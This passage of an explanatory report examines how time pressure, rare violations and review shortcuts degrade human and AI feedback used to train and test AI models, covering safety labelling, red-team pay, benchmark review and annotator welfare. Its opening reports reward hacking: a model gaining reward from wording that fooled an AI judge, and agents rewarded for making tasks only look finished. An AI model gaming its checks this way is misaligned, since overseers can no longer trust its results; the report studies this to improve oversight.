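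The models in these experiments are much weaker than those of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the ones they make may take longer to find, so a time limit that was adequate for an older model may be too short.

### Automated judges with a partial view

Replacing hurried people with AI judges does not remove the feedback loop if the judges also miss part of the evidence. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers trained a model against an AI judge that scored its reasoning. When they rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording. The paper also cites an estimate that nine leading AI judges, whose mistakes often coincide, provide only about as much independent information as two.

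*OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide from the last five screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On tasks of more than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed tasks that they passed rose from 20% to 37%. A judge often cannot tell from the last few screens whether the earlier steps went well, just as a reader cannot check the beginning of a long answer by reading only its end. An agent trained on these verdicts would earn the same reward for making the task look finished on screen as for finishing it.

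## Time pressure on feedback about safety

Overlooked mistakes are especially harmful in safety work, where annotators judge whether a text is hateful, whether a chatbot should have refused a request or whether medical advice could hurt someone. Developers use these labels to train filters for harmful text and to teach chatbots what to refuse. Most items are harmless, so an annotator can hurry through hundreds of them without a visible mistake and then miss a harmful one.

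### Rare violations and misleading accuracy scores

Some kinds of violation almost never appear in ordinary use. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a filter for harmful text. The researchers found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. An annotator who read 250 randomly chosen prompts a day would see self-harm about once every ten working days.

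Accuracy is a poor measure of care when violations are rare. If a batch of 1,000 items contains 20 violations, an annotator who marks every item safe without reading any of them is 98% accurate. That exceeds the 97% target that a GlobalLogic annotator in Texas reported to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, although that target covered ratings of AI answers in general and may never have applied to a batch like this one.

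The table compares this annotator with two invented colleagues. The F1 score combines the share of violations the annotator found with the share of flagged items that were violations.

| Annotator | Violations found | Safe items wrongly flagged | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marks everything safe | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Hurried | 6 of 20 | 4 of 980 | 98.2% | 0.40 |
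| Careful | 18 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 96.8% | 0.53 |

The careful annotator finds three times as many violations as the hurried one, but is the only one of the three who misses a 97% target. Flagging a doubtful item is risky under such a target, because almost all items are safe and a wrong flag counts against the annotator as much as a missed threat.

Markov and colleagues stopped relying on accuracy, which they said could be "arbitrarily high" when violations are rare. For each category, their auditors checked 10 items that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the current model classified as probable violations, then calculated an F1 score. This audit exposes many mistakes that an accuracy figure would hide, but it omits any item that both the annotator and the model classified as safe.

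Developers can also increase the share of violations in the material they send to annotators. Markov and colleagues used the existing model to select likely violations and uncertain cases, which yielded up to 22 times as many violations as random selection. But even a 22-fold increase would raise a violation rate of 0.04% to only about 0.9%.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

People tend to miss things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect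 with probe trials* reports.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They analysed separately how well people distinguish targets from other things and how much evidence people demand before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to distinguish targets did not change reliably. Effects were larger in the smaller experiments, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one.

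People who expect to find nothing may also give up sooner. The leading theory of the effect includes a second threshold that sets how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. If this threshold is low, an annotator could stop reading a 1,000-word passage before reaching the sentence that breaks the rules. Inattention is another possible cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and concluded that drifting attention explained most of the misses.

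In the drift-diffusion model, expecting an item to be safe works like a first impression that favours "safe". The earlier calculation for first impressions therefore predicts that time pressure raises the share of violations that annotators miss much more than the share of safe items they wrongly flag.

Experiments do not clearly support that prediction. Caruso and colleagues expected short time limits to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, but found no significant difference between experiments without a limit and those with limits of 8 to 12 seconds or under 6 seconds. They point out that experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler images, which could hide a difference. Still, people can evidently miss rare targets without being in a hurry, and slowing them down does not reliably help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that it failed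 in one set of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, though Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays helped.

### From images to text

There is much less evidence on reading. In *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour* (Jethani, 2011), people judged whether documents were relevant when 10%, 50% or 90% of them were. They made the fewest mistakes at 50% and the most at 90%, but the difference in quality between 10% and 50% was not significant. This is some evidence against a strong effect of prevalence in text, although most safety violations are far rarer than 10%. But in an experiment with 300 emails, cyberattacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common.

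Feedback on their labels may determine whether annotators flag too little or too much. The low-prevalence effect is stronger when people learn after each item whether they were right, probably because the feedback keeps confirming that almost nothing is a target. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they instead widen the category to include borderline cases as true examples become rare. A text annotator who never learns which labels were right might therefore flag too much.

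Annotators do get feedback if the vendor tells them how they did on hidden test items, and the mix of those items affects their other work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the ordinary images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the test images for some participants and 50% for others.

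When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells and participants answered yes or no, individuals missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells. Labels that combined nine people's answers still missed 28%, and image-recognition models trained on those labels missed 24%. Participants who saw equal numbers of cancerous and non-cancerous cells in the test images missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, and so did models trained on their labels.

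Adding annotators can increase errors. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, and only 10% of the images showed them. The students missed 51% of these cells on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more, as happens whenever most of the voters are wrong.

These results are good evidence that annotators' failures to spot rare cases carry over into a trained model. The study did not test time pressure, because the platform let participants take as long as they liked over each image. Spotting a rare blood cell also differs from spotting a threat buried in a long conversation, though a vendor could easily repeat the test with text.

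### Rules that depend on context and keep changing

Annotators often cannot recognise a violation from a single sentence. "I will kill you" counted as violence under OpenAI's 2022 categories, but Markov and colleagues note that it may be acceptable in fiction. The rules also distinguished hateful statements from quotations of them in a commentary, and erotic material from sex education. A hurried annotator who reads only the most alarming sentence will tend to flag the commentary, and one who reads only the opening may miss a threat further down.

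Markov and colleagues found that when instructions were vague, annotators fell back on their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels made the model harder to train. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Such revisions make the rules easier to apply consistently, but annotators need time to learn them.

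If the safety rules run to 5,000 words, an annotator who reads 238 words a minute needs 21 minutes to read them once. Rereading them after each of three revisions takes more than an hour, enough time for twelve five-minute tasks. An annotator who skips the latest revision will keep applying the old rule, and their labels will match those of colleagues who also skipped it.

A fact checker in Florida said in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often seemed thrown together, with three or four revisions in quick succession and hundreds of hours of work wasted. This worker guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. Even as a guess, the figure is a reason not to blame every bad label on time pressure. In the same survey, only 13% of respondents said they always received adequate training for their tasks.

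### Sama's work for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, describes fast-paced safety labelling in the months before ChatGPT's release. It draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people in Kenya, in three teams, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

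OpenAI used the labels to train a tool that detects toxic text and built it into ChatGPT, where it could stop harmful answers before they reached users. OpenAI confirmed that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data. A violation that annotators missed could have affected both what the filter let through and what later models learned from.

Three Sama employees said that they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, whereas the company put the figure at 70. Without breaks, workers would have about 2.2 to 3.6 minutes per passage by the employees' account and 7.7 minutes by Sama's.

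| Passages per shift | Source of the figure | Time per passage |
|---:|---|---:|
| 70 | Sama | 7.7 minutes |
| 150 | Workers' lower figure | 3.6 minutes |
| 250 | Workers' upper figure | 2.2 minutes |

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 238 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes 4.2 minutes to read, which is well under the average time per passage implied by Sama's figure but over the average implied by either of the workers' figures. If the passages averaged 500 words, reading 250 of them would take 8 hours and 45 minutes, leaving 15 minutes of the shift for labelling. Perrigo does not give an average length, so the workers' upper figure may have been feasible for a batch of short passages.

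It is also unclear who set the pace. OpenAI said it had issued no productivity targets. The contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so OpenAI would have received more labels for the same money if the teams worked faster. Workers could earn commission for accuracy and speed, but three employees said this raised the most junior workers' take-home pay only from $1.32 to at most $1.44 an hour. Sama said workers on the project earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

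One labelling question shows why reading to the end mattered. A Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a sexual story as sexual violence when it was clearly non-consensual at the start but became ambiguous later. Someone who had read only the opening would have had no doubt about the label. The document that records her question contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

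Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project to collect illegal and violent images. It later stopped doing content moderation altogether. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI labels data today. Perrigo does not report how accurate the labels were, so the case does not show that hurried labels let harmful text into ChatGPT.

### Distressing material, pace and judgement

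All four Sama employees said they were mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They were entitled to counselling, but said sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama disputed part of this account and said therapists were available at any time.

More recent accounts describe similar pressure. Siasat's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, describes Monsumi Murmu, a 26-year-old in the Indian state of Jharkhand who views at least 800 violent or sexual videos and images a day to train AI systems. In an eight-hour day, that would leave an average of at most 36 seconds for each, though it is not clear whether 800 is a quota. Murmu could not sleep during her first months in the job, but later stopped reacting to the images and said she felt "blank".

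Workers may not have chosen this material. Siasat also describes Raina Singh, who worked on messages and scams for six months before her employer moved her without notice to content that included child sexual abuse. In the United States, 70% of respondents to the union survey had received a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. A Telus worker could opt out but feared that no tasks would then be available.

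Recovering from distressing material takes time that a quota does not include. An annotator with an hourly target who takes a ten-minute break after a disturbing video must either miss the target or go through the next videos faster. In the union survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support, 11% had paid "wellness time" and 1% had a limit on time spent with sensitive content. A Cynet contractor working for GlobalLogic recalled that people who found a task distressing had to ask a team lead before leaving it.

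The harm to workers is not in serious doubt. Workers in different countries and companies describe lost sleep, intrusive images and emotional numbness, and researchers who study moderators report the same symptoms. These accounts do not show how common the harm is, or how much of it comes from the pace of the work rather than the material. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told The Guardian that she had yet to see evidence of moderators who escaped psychological harm.

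None of these accounts compares a worker's labels from before and after months of exposure to distressing material, so any harm to the resulting models is inferred. An exhausted annotator probably takes in material more slowly, and someone who dreads the next paragraph has a reason to choose a label before reading it. Numbness might make a moderately violent video look ordinary. But experience could also help, because someone who has seen thousands of such videos may recognise a violation at once. A vendor could test whether distressing material affects labelling by giving annotators similar test items at the start and end of a shift, then comparing the results of those who had worked on such material with the results of those who had not.

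### Adversarial testing against the clock

Some Outlier tasks paid people to provoke harmful answers, but only if the model failed within two hours. A former worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that how long this took depended on the model, not on the tester.

Paying testers only for failures favours the kinds of failure they already know how to find. Suppose a tester earns $50 for each harmful answer, and a familiar approach takes an hour on average to produce one while an untried idea takes eight. Even without a time limit, the tester earns $50 an hour with the familiar approach and $6.25 with the new one. A two-hour limit makes the difference larger, and if the new idea needs three hours of preparation before it can work, the tester never earns anything from it.

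The developer may instead want testers to look for new weaknesses. More examples of a known weakness can help check that a repair works, but the hundredth adds little. The first example of an unknown weakness may reveal a whole class of harmful answers. Developers can already use AI attackers to repeat familiar methods cheaply, so human testers are most useful for the slow and unusual attempts that this payment rule discourages.

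The rule can also distort the record. A tester who stops at the first failure isn't paid to find out whether the same weakness affects other subjects. Near the end of the slot, a tester is tempted to report a borderline answer as a failure, because otherwise the two hours go unpaid. If the developer keeps only the successful attempts, it cannot tell whether the model lacks a particular weakness or testers didn't have time to look for it.

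The arguments for a deadline are that it limits the cost of a search that might otherwise go on forever, and that many real attackers also try easy methods first. Paying for success gives testers a reason to keep trying when a client cannot judge their effort. An hourly wage with a bonus for new kinds of failure would preserve some of that incentive while still paying testers for unsuccessful searches.

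The evidence for timed, unpaid slots comes from one worker's description of certain projects on one platform. It shows that this worker had a strong incentive, but no published study compares the failures testers find in two hours with those they find in twenty. The effect on the models' safety is still a prediction based on how the work is paid.

### Medical and legal answers

Dangerous mistakes in a chatbot's answers can be as hard to find as rare violations. Suppose 2% of its medical answers contain a dangerous error and a proper check takes six minutes. Properly checking 100 answers takes ten hours and finds two errors, so 98 of the checks change nothing. A rater who approves every answer after two minutes finishes in 3 hours and 20 minutes and is right 98% of the time.

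Alba reported that in 2023, contract workers on Google's Bard had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. One rater compared two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and scored them for helpfulness and relevance. An answer about a law may be wrong because it is out of date, which a reader cannot tell from its wording. Finding the current law could take longer than the three minutes that some Bard tasks allowed, and the guidelines did not require a rigorous fact check. Google later told Gemini raters to stop skipping specialised prompts, which may have given more such answers to people who could not check them.

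Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, questioned why the system that gives a weather forecast should also advise on medication doses. The same objection applies to giving raters the same amount of time to check both. A rater can compare a forecast with a weather service in seconds, and a mistake might leave the user caught in the rain. A dose may depend on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, so even a rater who finds the standard figure still has to check whether it suits the patient.

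Alba's account is good evidence that raters worked under poor conditions for judging such answers. Alba does not say how many dangerous answers they approved or connect a particular rating to something Bard later told a user, so any harm to users is an inference.

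## Checking quality and deciding where time is spent

Vendors and developers use hidden test items, minimum times, agreement scores, repeated labels and second reviews to catch careless work. Each check misses some kinds of mistake and takes paid time that the client could have spent on more labels or more time for each label.

### Hidden test items

A test item is a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks. Annotators who can't tell which tasks are tests have a reason to do all of them carefully. If 5% of tasks are tests, the vendor pays about 5% more for the same number of useful labels, plus the cost of working out the correct answers.

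A few test items provide little evidence of how careful an annotator is. The table uses the invented annotator from earlier, who gets 90% of tasks right when careful and 75% when hurrying.

| Test items | Pass mark | Chance that a careful annotator fails | Chance that a hurried annotator passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 18 | 32% | 9% |
| 100 | 83 | 1% | 4% |

At five minutes per task, a full-time annotator does about 480 tasks a week, and 24 of those would be tests. A vendor that scores annotators weekly on so few tests will penalise many careful people for bad luck. Collecting 100 test results takes about a month, and by then a hurried annotator has completed about 1,900 ordinary tasks.

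Test items also tend to be easy. The vendor needs items whose answers are certain, so it favours clear cases, and hurried annotators get most of those right. If the vendor reuses test items, annotators may recognise them and slow down only on those items. If the answer key is wrong, the vendor marks down the people who checked most thoroughly.

### Minimum times

Software can enforce a minimum time by blocking or flagging judgments submitted too soon. For a comparison of two 500-word answers, a minimum of 100 seconds corresponds to reading 600 words a minute. That would catch someone who clicks without reading, but not the student who took a median of 108 seconds to compare two stories of that length.

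Enforcing a minimum time on each item doesn't show whether an annotator is reading or just waiting. An annotator on a piece rate can leave the page open and do another task in the meantime. Workers judging search results seemed to do better when they had to keep looking for 30 seconds, so a minimum may help when the task is short and there is nothing else to do. It takes almost no effort to enforce, but it wastes practised annotators' time on easy items. Flagging fast work for someone to check is therefore fairer than rejecting it automatically.

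### Agreement scores and repeated labels

Agreement scores need no answer key, but they are hard to interpret when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 20 of the same 1,000 items as harmful, and only 10 of those items are the same. They agree on 98% of all items. Because both call almost everything safe, they would agree on 96.08% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49.

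Another measure, Gwet's AC1, calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.98 for the same labels. *Counting on Consensus* describes it as more stable when one label dominates. A client that required a score of 0.8 would accept the work using AC1 and reject it using the other measure. For a safety filter, the most useful fact is that each annotator flagged only half of the items the other flagged, which barely lowers AC1.

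*Counting on Consensus* advises researchers to publish confidence intervals with agreement scores and to look at where annotators disagree. It also cites critics who consider fixed agreement thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks. If annotators' pay depends on meeting such a threshold, they have a reason to choose the label they expect their colleagues to choose instead of the one they think is right.

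A vendor can also give the same item to the same annotator twice, some days apart. If she slips at random on a share *e* of two-way choices, her answers match with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². A match rate of 80% therefore implies slips on about 11% of items. Repeating items also works for matters of taste, but it won't catch someone who always picks the longer answer, because her answers will match perfectly. Each repeat also costs as much as a new label.

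### One careful label or several fast ones

A majority vote removes many random mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

With five annotators it is 94.2%.

Most of this gain disappears if the annotators share a shortcut. Suppose the same misleading feature fools every hurried annotator on 15% of items, and independent mistakes on the other items lower each person's accuracy to the same 80%. Combining three votes then raises accuracy to only 84%, and no number of votes can raise it above 85%.

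The table adds labeling time, assuming that a quick label takes three minutes and a careful one takes nine, and that an annotator working carefully is right 90% of the time on any item and avoids the shortcut.

| Method | Paid minutes per item | Accuracy, independent mistakes | Accuracy, shared shortcut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One quick label | 3 | 80% | 80% |
| One careful label | 9 | 90% | 90% |
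| Majority of three quick labels | 9 | 90% | 84% |
| Majority of five quick labels | 15 | 94% | 85% |
| Two quick labels, then a careful one if they differ | 8.9 (6.8 with the shortcut) | 93% | 84% |

Three quick labels match one careful label only because hurrying saves two-thirds of the time here. If a quick label took five minutes and were right 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, three of them would take 15 minutes and together be right only 84% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

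When annotators' mistakes are independent, the most efficient method in the table is to collect two quick labels per item and spend the careful annotation time on items where they differ. This method misses items where both annotators made the same mistake. A client can estimate how common these are by also sending careful annotators a random sample of the items where the quick labels agreed.

For training data, it is often better to label each pair only once, provided that the developer has plenty of unlabelled pairs and the mistakes are random. By the earlier measure of information, (1 − 2*e*)², three different pairs with one quick label each provide 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 units, whereas one pair with a three-person majority provides 0.63. Majority votes are more useful for test items and benchmarks, where every answer should be right.

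### Ten images a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, took fast labelling much further. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched a stream of images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed the space bar when they saw a target, such as a dog. The researchers told workers that nobody could catch every one. A few images with known answers in each stream let the researchers calibrate each worker's speed and reject people who reacted to none of them.

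People pressed the key late, usually when another image was already on screen. In a calibration test with 1,000 workers, the delay averaged 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92. The researchers could therefore treat each key press as evidence about the images shown roughly 400 milliseconds earlier. Every worker saw the images in a different order, so a dog had different neighbours each time, and the researchers could identify it by combining the evidence from five workers.

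The table compares this fast method, which used five workers (two for the articles), with three people working at their own pace. Precision is the share of selected items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the workers found.

| Task | Seconds per item, usual and fast | Precision, usual and fast | Recall, usual and fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding things in images | 1.7, 0.1 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.81 |
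| Finding positive tweets | 4.25, 0.25 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.84 |
| Finding synonyms | 6.23, 0.6 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.86 |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33, 2 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.81 |

For images, total viewing time fell from 5.1 seconds to half a second with no loss of precision. These times exclude the instructions and the countdown before each stream, which matter when a stream of 100 images lasts only ten seconds. Using ten workers per image instead of five raised recall to 0.96, and the method was still about five times as fast as the usual method. A questionnaire showed no significant increase in mental workload.

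The method worked because Krishna and colleagues understood the main source of error and could spread it across different images by shuffling them. They had no similar fix for mistakes that workers shared. Of the images that workers missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category, and the researchers warn that a dataset of dogs made this way might lack rare breeds. Workers also did badly when they had to react to images without a dog. Recall was 0.31 at a tenth of a second and reached 0.90 only at half a second.

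This kind of speed therefore suits yes-or-no questions that people can answer at a glance, when the client has plenty of unlabelled material and can accept missing some examples. Someone collecting dog photographs can make up for missed ones by looking through more, but a safety team can't do the same after missing a fifth of all threats. The method also wouldn't work for comparing long answers. The articles averaged 105 words, too many to read in two seconds, so workers must have spotted the topic from a few words.

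The conditions also differed from those under a quota. The researchers found the right speed by trial, slowing the pace where precision began to fall, and did not punish individual misses.

### The five-minute check in Humanity's Last Exam

A second review helps only if the reviewer has time to find the mistake. The best-documented example comes from a benchmark, a set of questions for testing AI models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Human reviewers saw only the questions that several leading AI models had failed to answer correctly, which came to about 13,000.

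The reviewers had graduate degrees, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, but they could mark a question "unsure" if the answer did not convince them.

The limit reduced the time spent on review. At these rates, the first round took between 650 and 3,250 hours, whereas checking all 13,000 questions for an hour each would have taken 13,000 hours. If only the 2,500 questions that the organisers eventually published had been checked for an hour each, the work would have taken 2,500 hours, which is comparable to the time spent on the quick reviews.

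Requiring questions to defeat AI models made careful checking more important, because a model also "fails" a question when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions had a wrong key and the models solved 85% of the sound ones, about 142 sound questions would pass the screening along with all 50 faulty ones, raising the share with a wrong key from 5% to 26%. The real figures are unknown, but any such screening raises that share.

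In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, used human review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures. They had experts check two samples of 300 questions, let the original contributors respond, and removed or revised problem questions between the two rounds. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11% to 20%. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18% with several reviewers, and 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of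 the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting an error. The benchmark's creators argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the question, and that some answers depend on the contributor's own unpublished experiments.

They also acknowledged that the short review was a limitation. After publication, they invited the public to report errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and announced a version that would be updated regularly.

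Later corrections suggest that the problems went well beyond biology and chemistry. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions also covered explanations and formatting, so a revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. If their scores on the other questions hardly changed, these gains imply that 18% to 33% of all questions had such faults.

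That inference is rough, and Zhai and colleagues used AI models' solutions as supporting evidence, which could have pulled some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The evidence does show that review by qualified people doesn't guarantee correct answers when nobody has to check them fully. How many of the faults more time would have prevented is unknown, because nobody has compared five-minute reviews with longer ones on the same questions.

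### Allowances based on observed times

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends in its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* that developers set time allowances by piloting the project with people like those who will do the real work. The estimated time should include reading the instructions, training and reviewing the work before submission. Developers should then keep tracking completion times and adjust both targets and pay.

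Time spent on checking and instructions can substantially raise the fair rate for a task. If a task takes five minutes, half a minute of checking before submission and 20 minutes of instructions spread over 40 tasks bring the true time to six minutes. Annotators can then finish 10 tasks an hour instead of 12, so at $18 an hour the fair rate per task is $1.80 instead of $1.50. The client must either pay 20% more or accept fewer labels for the same budget.

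Pay also depends on which average the client uses. In the earlier example of nine four-minute tasks and one fourteen-minute task, the median is four minutes but the mean is five, so a client that sets pay by the median leaves a fifth of the working time unpaid.

Observed times are misleading if annotators were already hurrying. People who have five minutes will mostly finish in five, so five will seem to be enough. Continually adjusting targets is also risky, because annotators will learn to slow down if the client shortens the allowance whenever they get faster. A client can reduce both problems by measuring times without a deadline and promising not to shorten the allowance before the project ends.

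### Room for doubt and for hard items

Annotators who have no way to say "I cannot judge this" have to guess. Suppose an annotator can judge 70% of two-way comparisons, with 95% accuracy, and would have to guess on the rest. If she labels everything, she is right 81.5% of the time, and each item yields (1 − 2 × 0.185)² ≈ 0.40 units of information on average. If she labels only what she can judge, the average over all items, including those she skips, is 0.7 × 0.9² ≈ 0.57, which is over 40% more.

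Using the "cannot judge" option must not lower an annotator's pay or score. This is easy with hourly pay. With a piece rate, annotators who earn the full rate for "cannot judge" can make money by choosing it for every item, but if they earn nothing for it, they will guess. As with skipped tasks, the client still needs someone who can label the unanswered items.

Confidence ratings keep more of the information. If an annotator reports 60% confidence in one choice and 95% in another, the developer can give the first label less weight and have that item checked again. The rating takes only seconds, but people use confidence scales differently. They can also be confidently wrong, like the participants who became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes after researching them. The developer should therefore use items with known answers to test whether each annotator's confidence predicts accuracy.

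Clients can also plan extra time for items that look hard from the start, such as long texts and technical subjects. They can then use low confidence and disagreement to find hard items that nobody predicted. Clients pay for extra time only on these items, but they need a pool of annotators who are free to work slowly.

### What response times reveal

Some of the training methods described earlier treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the drift-diffusion model to combine choices with response times.

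The drift *v* now stands for how strongly the annotator prefers answer A. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then tanh(*av*/*s*²). The mean time, as before, is that number multiplied by *a*/*v*, so

average choice ÷ mean time = *v*/*a*.

This ratio helps most when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With *a* and *s* equal to 1, people choose A 99% of the time at a drift of 2.3 and 99.9% of the time at a drift of 3.45. It would take over a thousand labels to distinguish these drifts using choices alone. But the mean time falls by about a third, from 0.43 to 0.29 units, which is much easier to detect.

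A quota would spoil the signal because it changes *a*, the amount of evidence an annotator waits for. If she lowers *a* from 1 to 0.5 to meet an hourly target, *v*/*a* doubles, and her unchanged preferences seem twice as strong. If she did this on every task, only the scale would change. But if she rushed only the last ten tasks of every hour, she would seem to care most about whichever items came up then. A strict cut-off would also hide differences between slow decisions, because they would all end at about the same time.

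Reading time is another obstacle. The formula applies only to the time spent deciding, but an annotator needs about four minutes to read two 500-word answers and perhaps a few seconds to choose between them. Variations in reading speed can easily hide differences in decision time. This may be one reason why response times helped with images but not with text in the studies described earlier. Recording times takes little extra work where the software already does it, but the method requires annotators to trust that a slow answer will not count against them.

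### Close contact with annotators

Some developers have described paying for careful work. OpenAI paid annotators by the hour for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, its 2020 work on training models to summarise text. Researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

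These figures show that the annotators had learned to judge as the researchers did, not that either group was right. OpenAI did not test hourly pay separately from training and feedback, so the contribution of pay is unknown. The company also acknowledged that the training set took thousands of hours of annotators' work and a lot of researchers' own time. That much researcher time is hard to provide for tens of thousands of contractors.

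OpenAI gave people much more time in a later project on computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT wrote critiques of programs, taking a median of about 50 minutes for each. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because a task was broken or not in English, so letting people decline tasks freely does not necessarily lead them to skip many. At $18 an hour, 50 minutes of work would cost $15, more than eleven times the $1.30 estimated earlier for a preference comparison, and experienced programmers usually earn more.

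### AI critics

Even 50 minutes was often not enough for contractors to find the bugs in a program. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in programs, then compared how many of the bugs other contractors and AI models found. CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors, found substantially more than the contractors did. The researchers attributed the contractors' results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. More time allows longer reviews, but it won't make someone an expert on an unfamiliar software library.

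Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring errors. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless".

The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critique invented fewer problems than the model alone and wrote more complete critiques than contractors without help. They often deleted the model's comments instead of simply accepting them, and less often added their own. An annotator with five minutes instead of 50 would have less time to test each comment, and a confident false alarm could then introduce a new mistake.

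In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only the search results and evidence, people judged better when to trust it. The researchers also found that using the AI's confidence to choose between its ratings and human ones worked better than relying on either alone.

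Evidence is a safer form of help than a verdict, but it takes longer to read, so tight time limits discourage its use. A developer that introduces an assistant and then cuts the time per task, reasoning that the work is now easier, could lose much of the benefit.

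## Standards, bargaining and law on the pace of annotation work

Most rules for annotators' work deal with pay and employment status, and affect the pace of work only indirectly. The table compares two voluntary standards, an EU directive, an international convention and a Californian law. The voluntary standards are Partnership on AI's guidelines for developers and the principles that Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, uses to rate employers. The convention is from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards.

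| Instrument | Time allowances | Monitoring | Unpaid overruns | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidelines | Set by pilot | No limits | Pay for all completed work | Nobody (voluntary) |
| Fairwork AI Principles | No criterion | No excessive surveillance | Minimum wage for all hours worked | Nobody (voluntary) |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No undue pressure from automated systems | Disclosure and limits on personal data | Only through employee status | Platforms, for work done in the EU |
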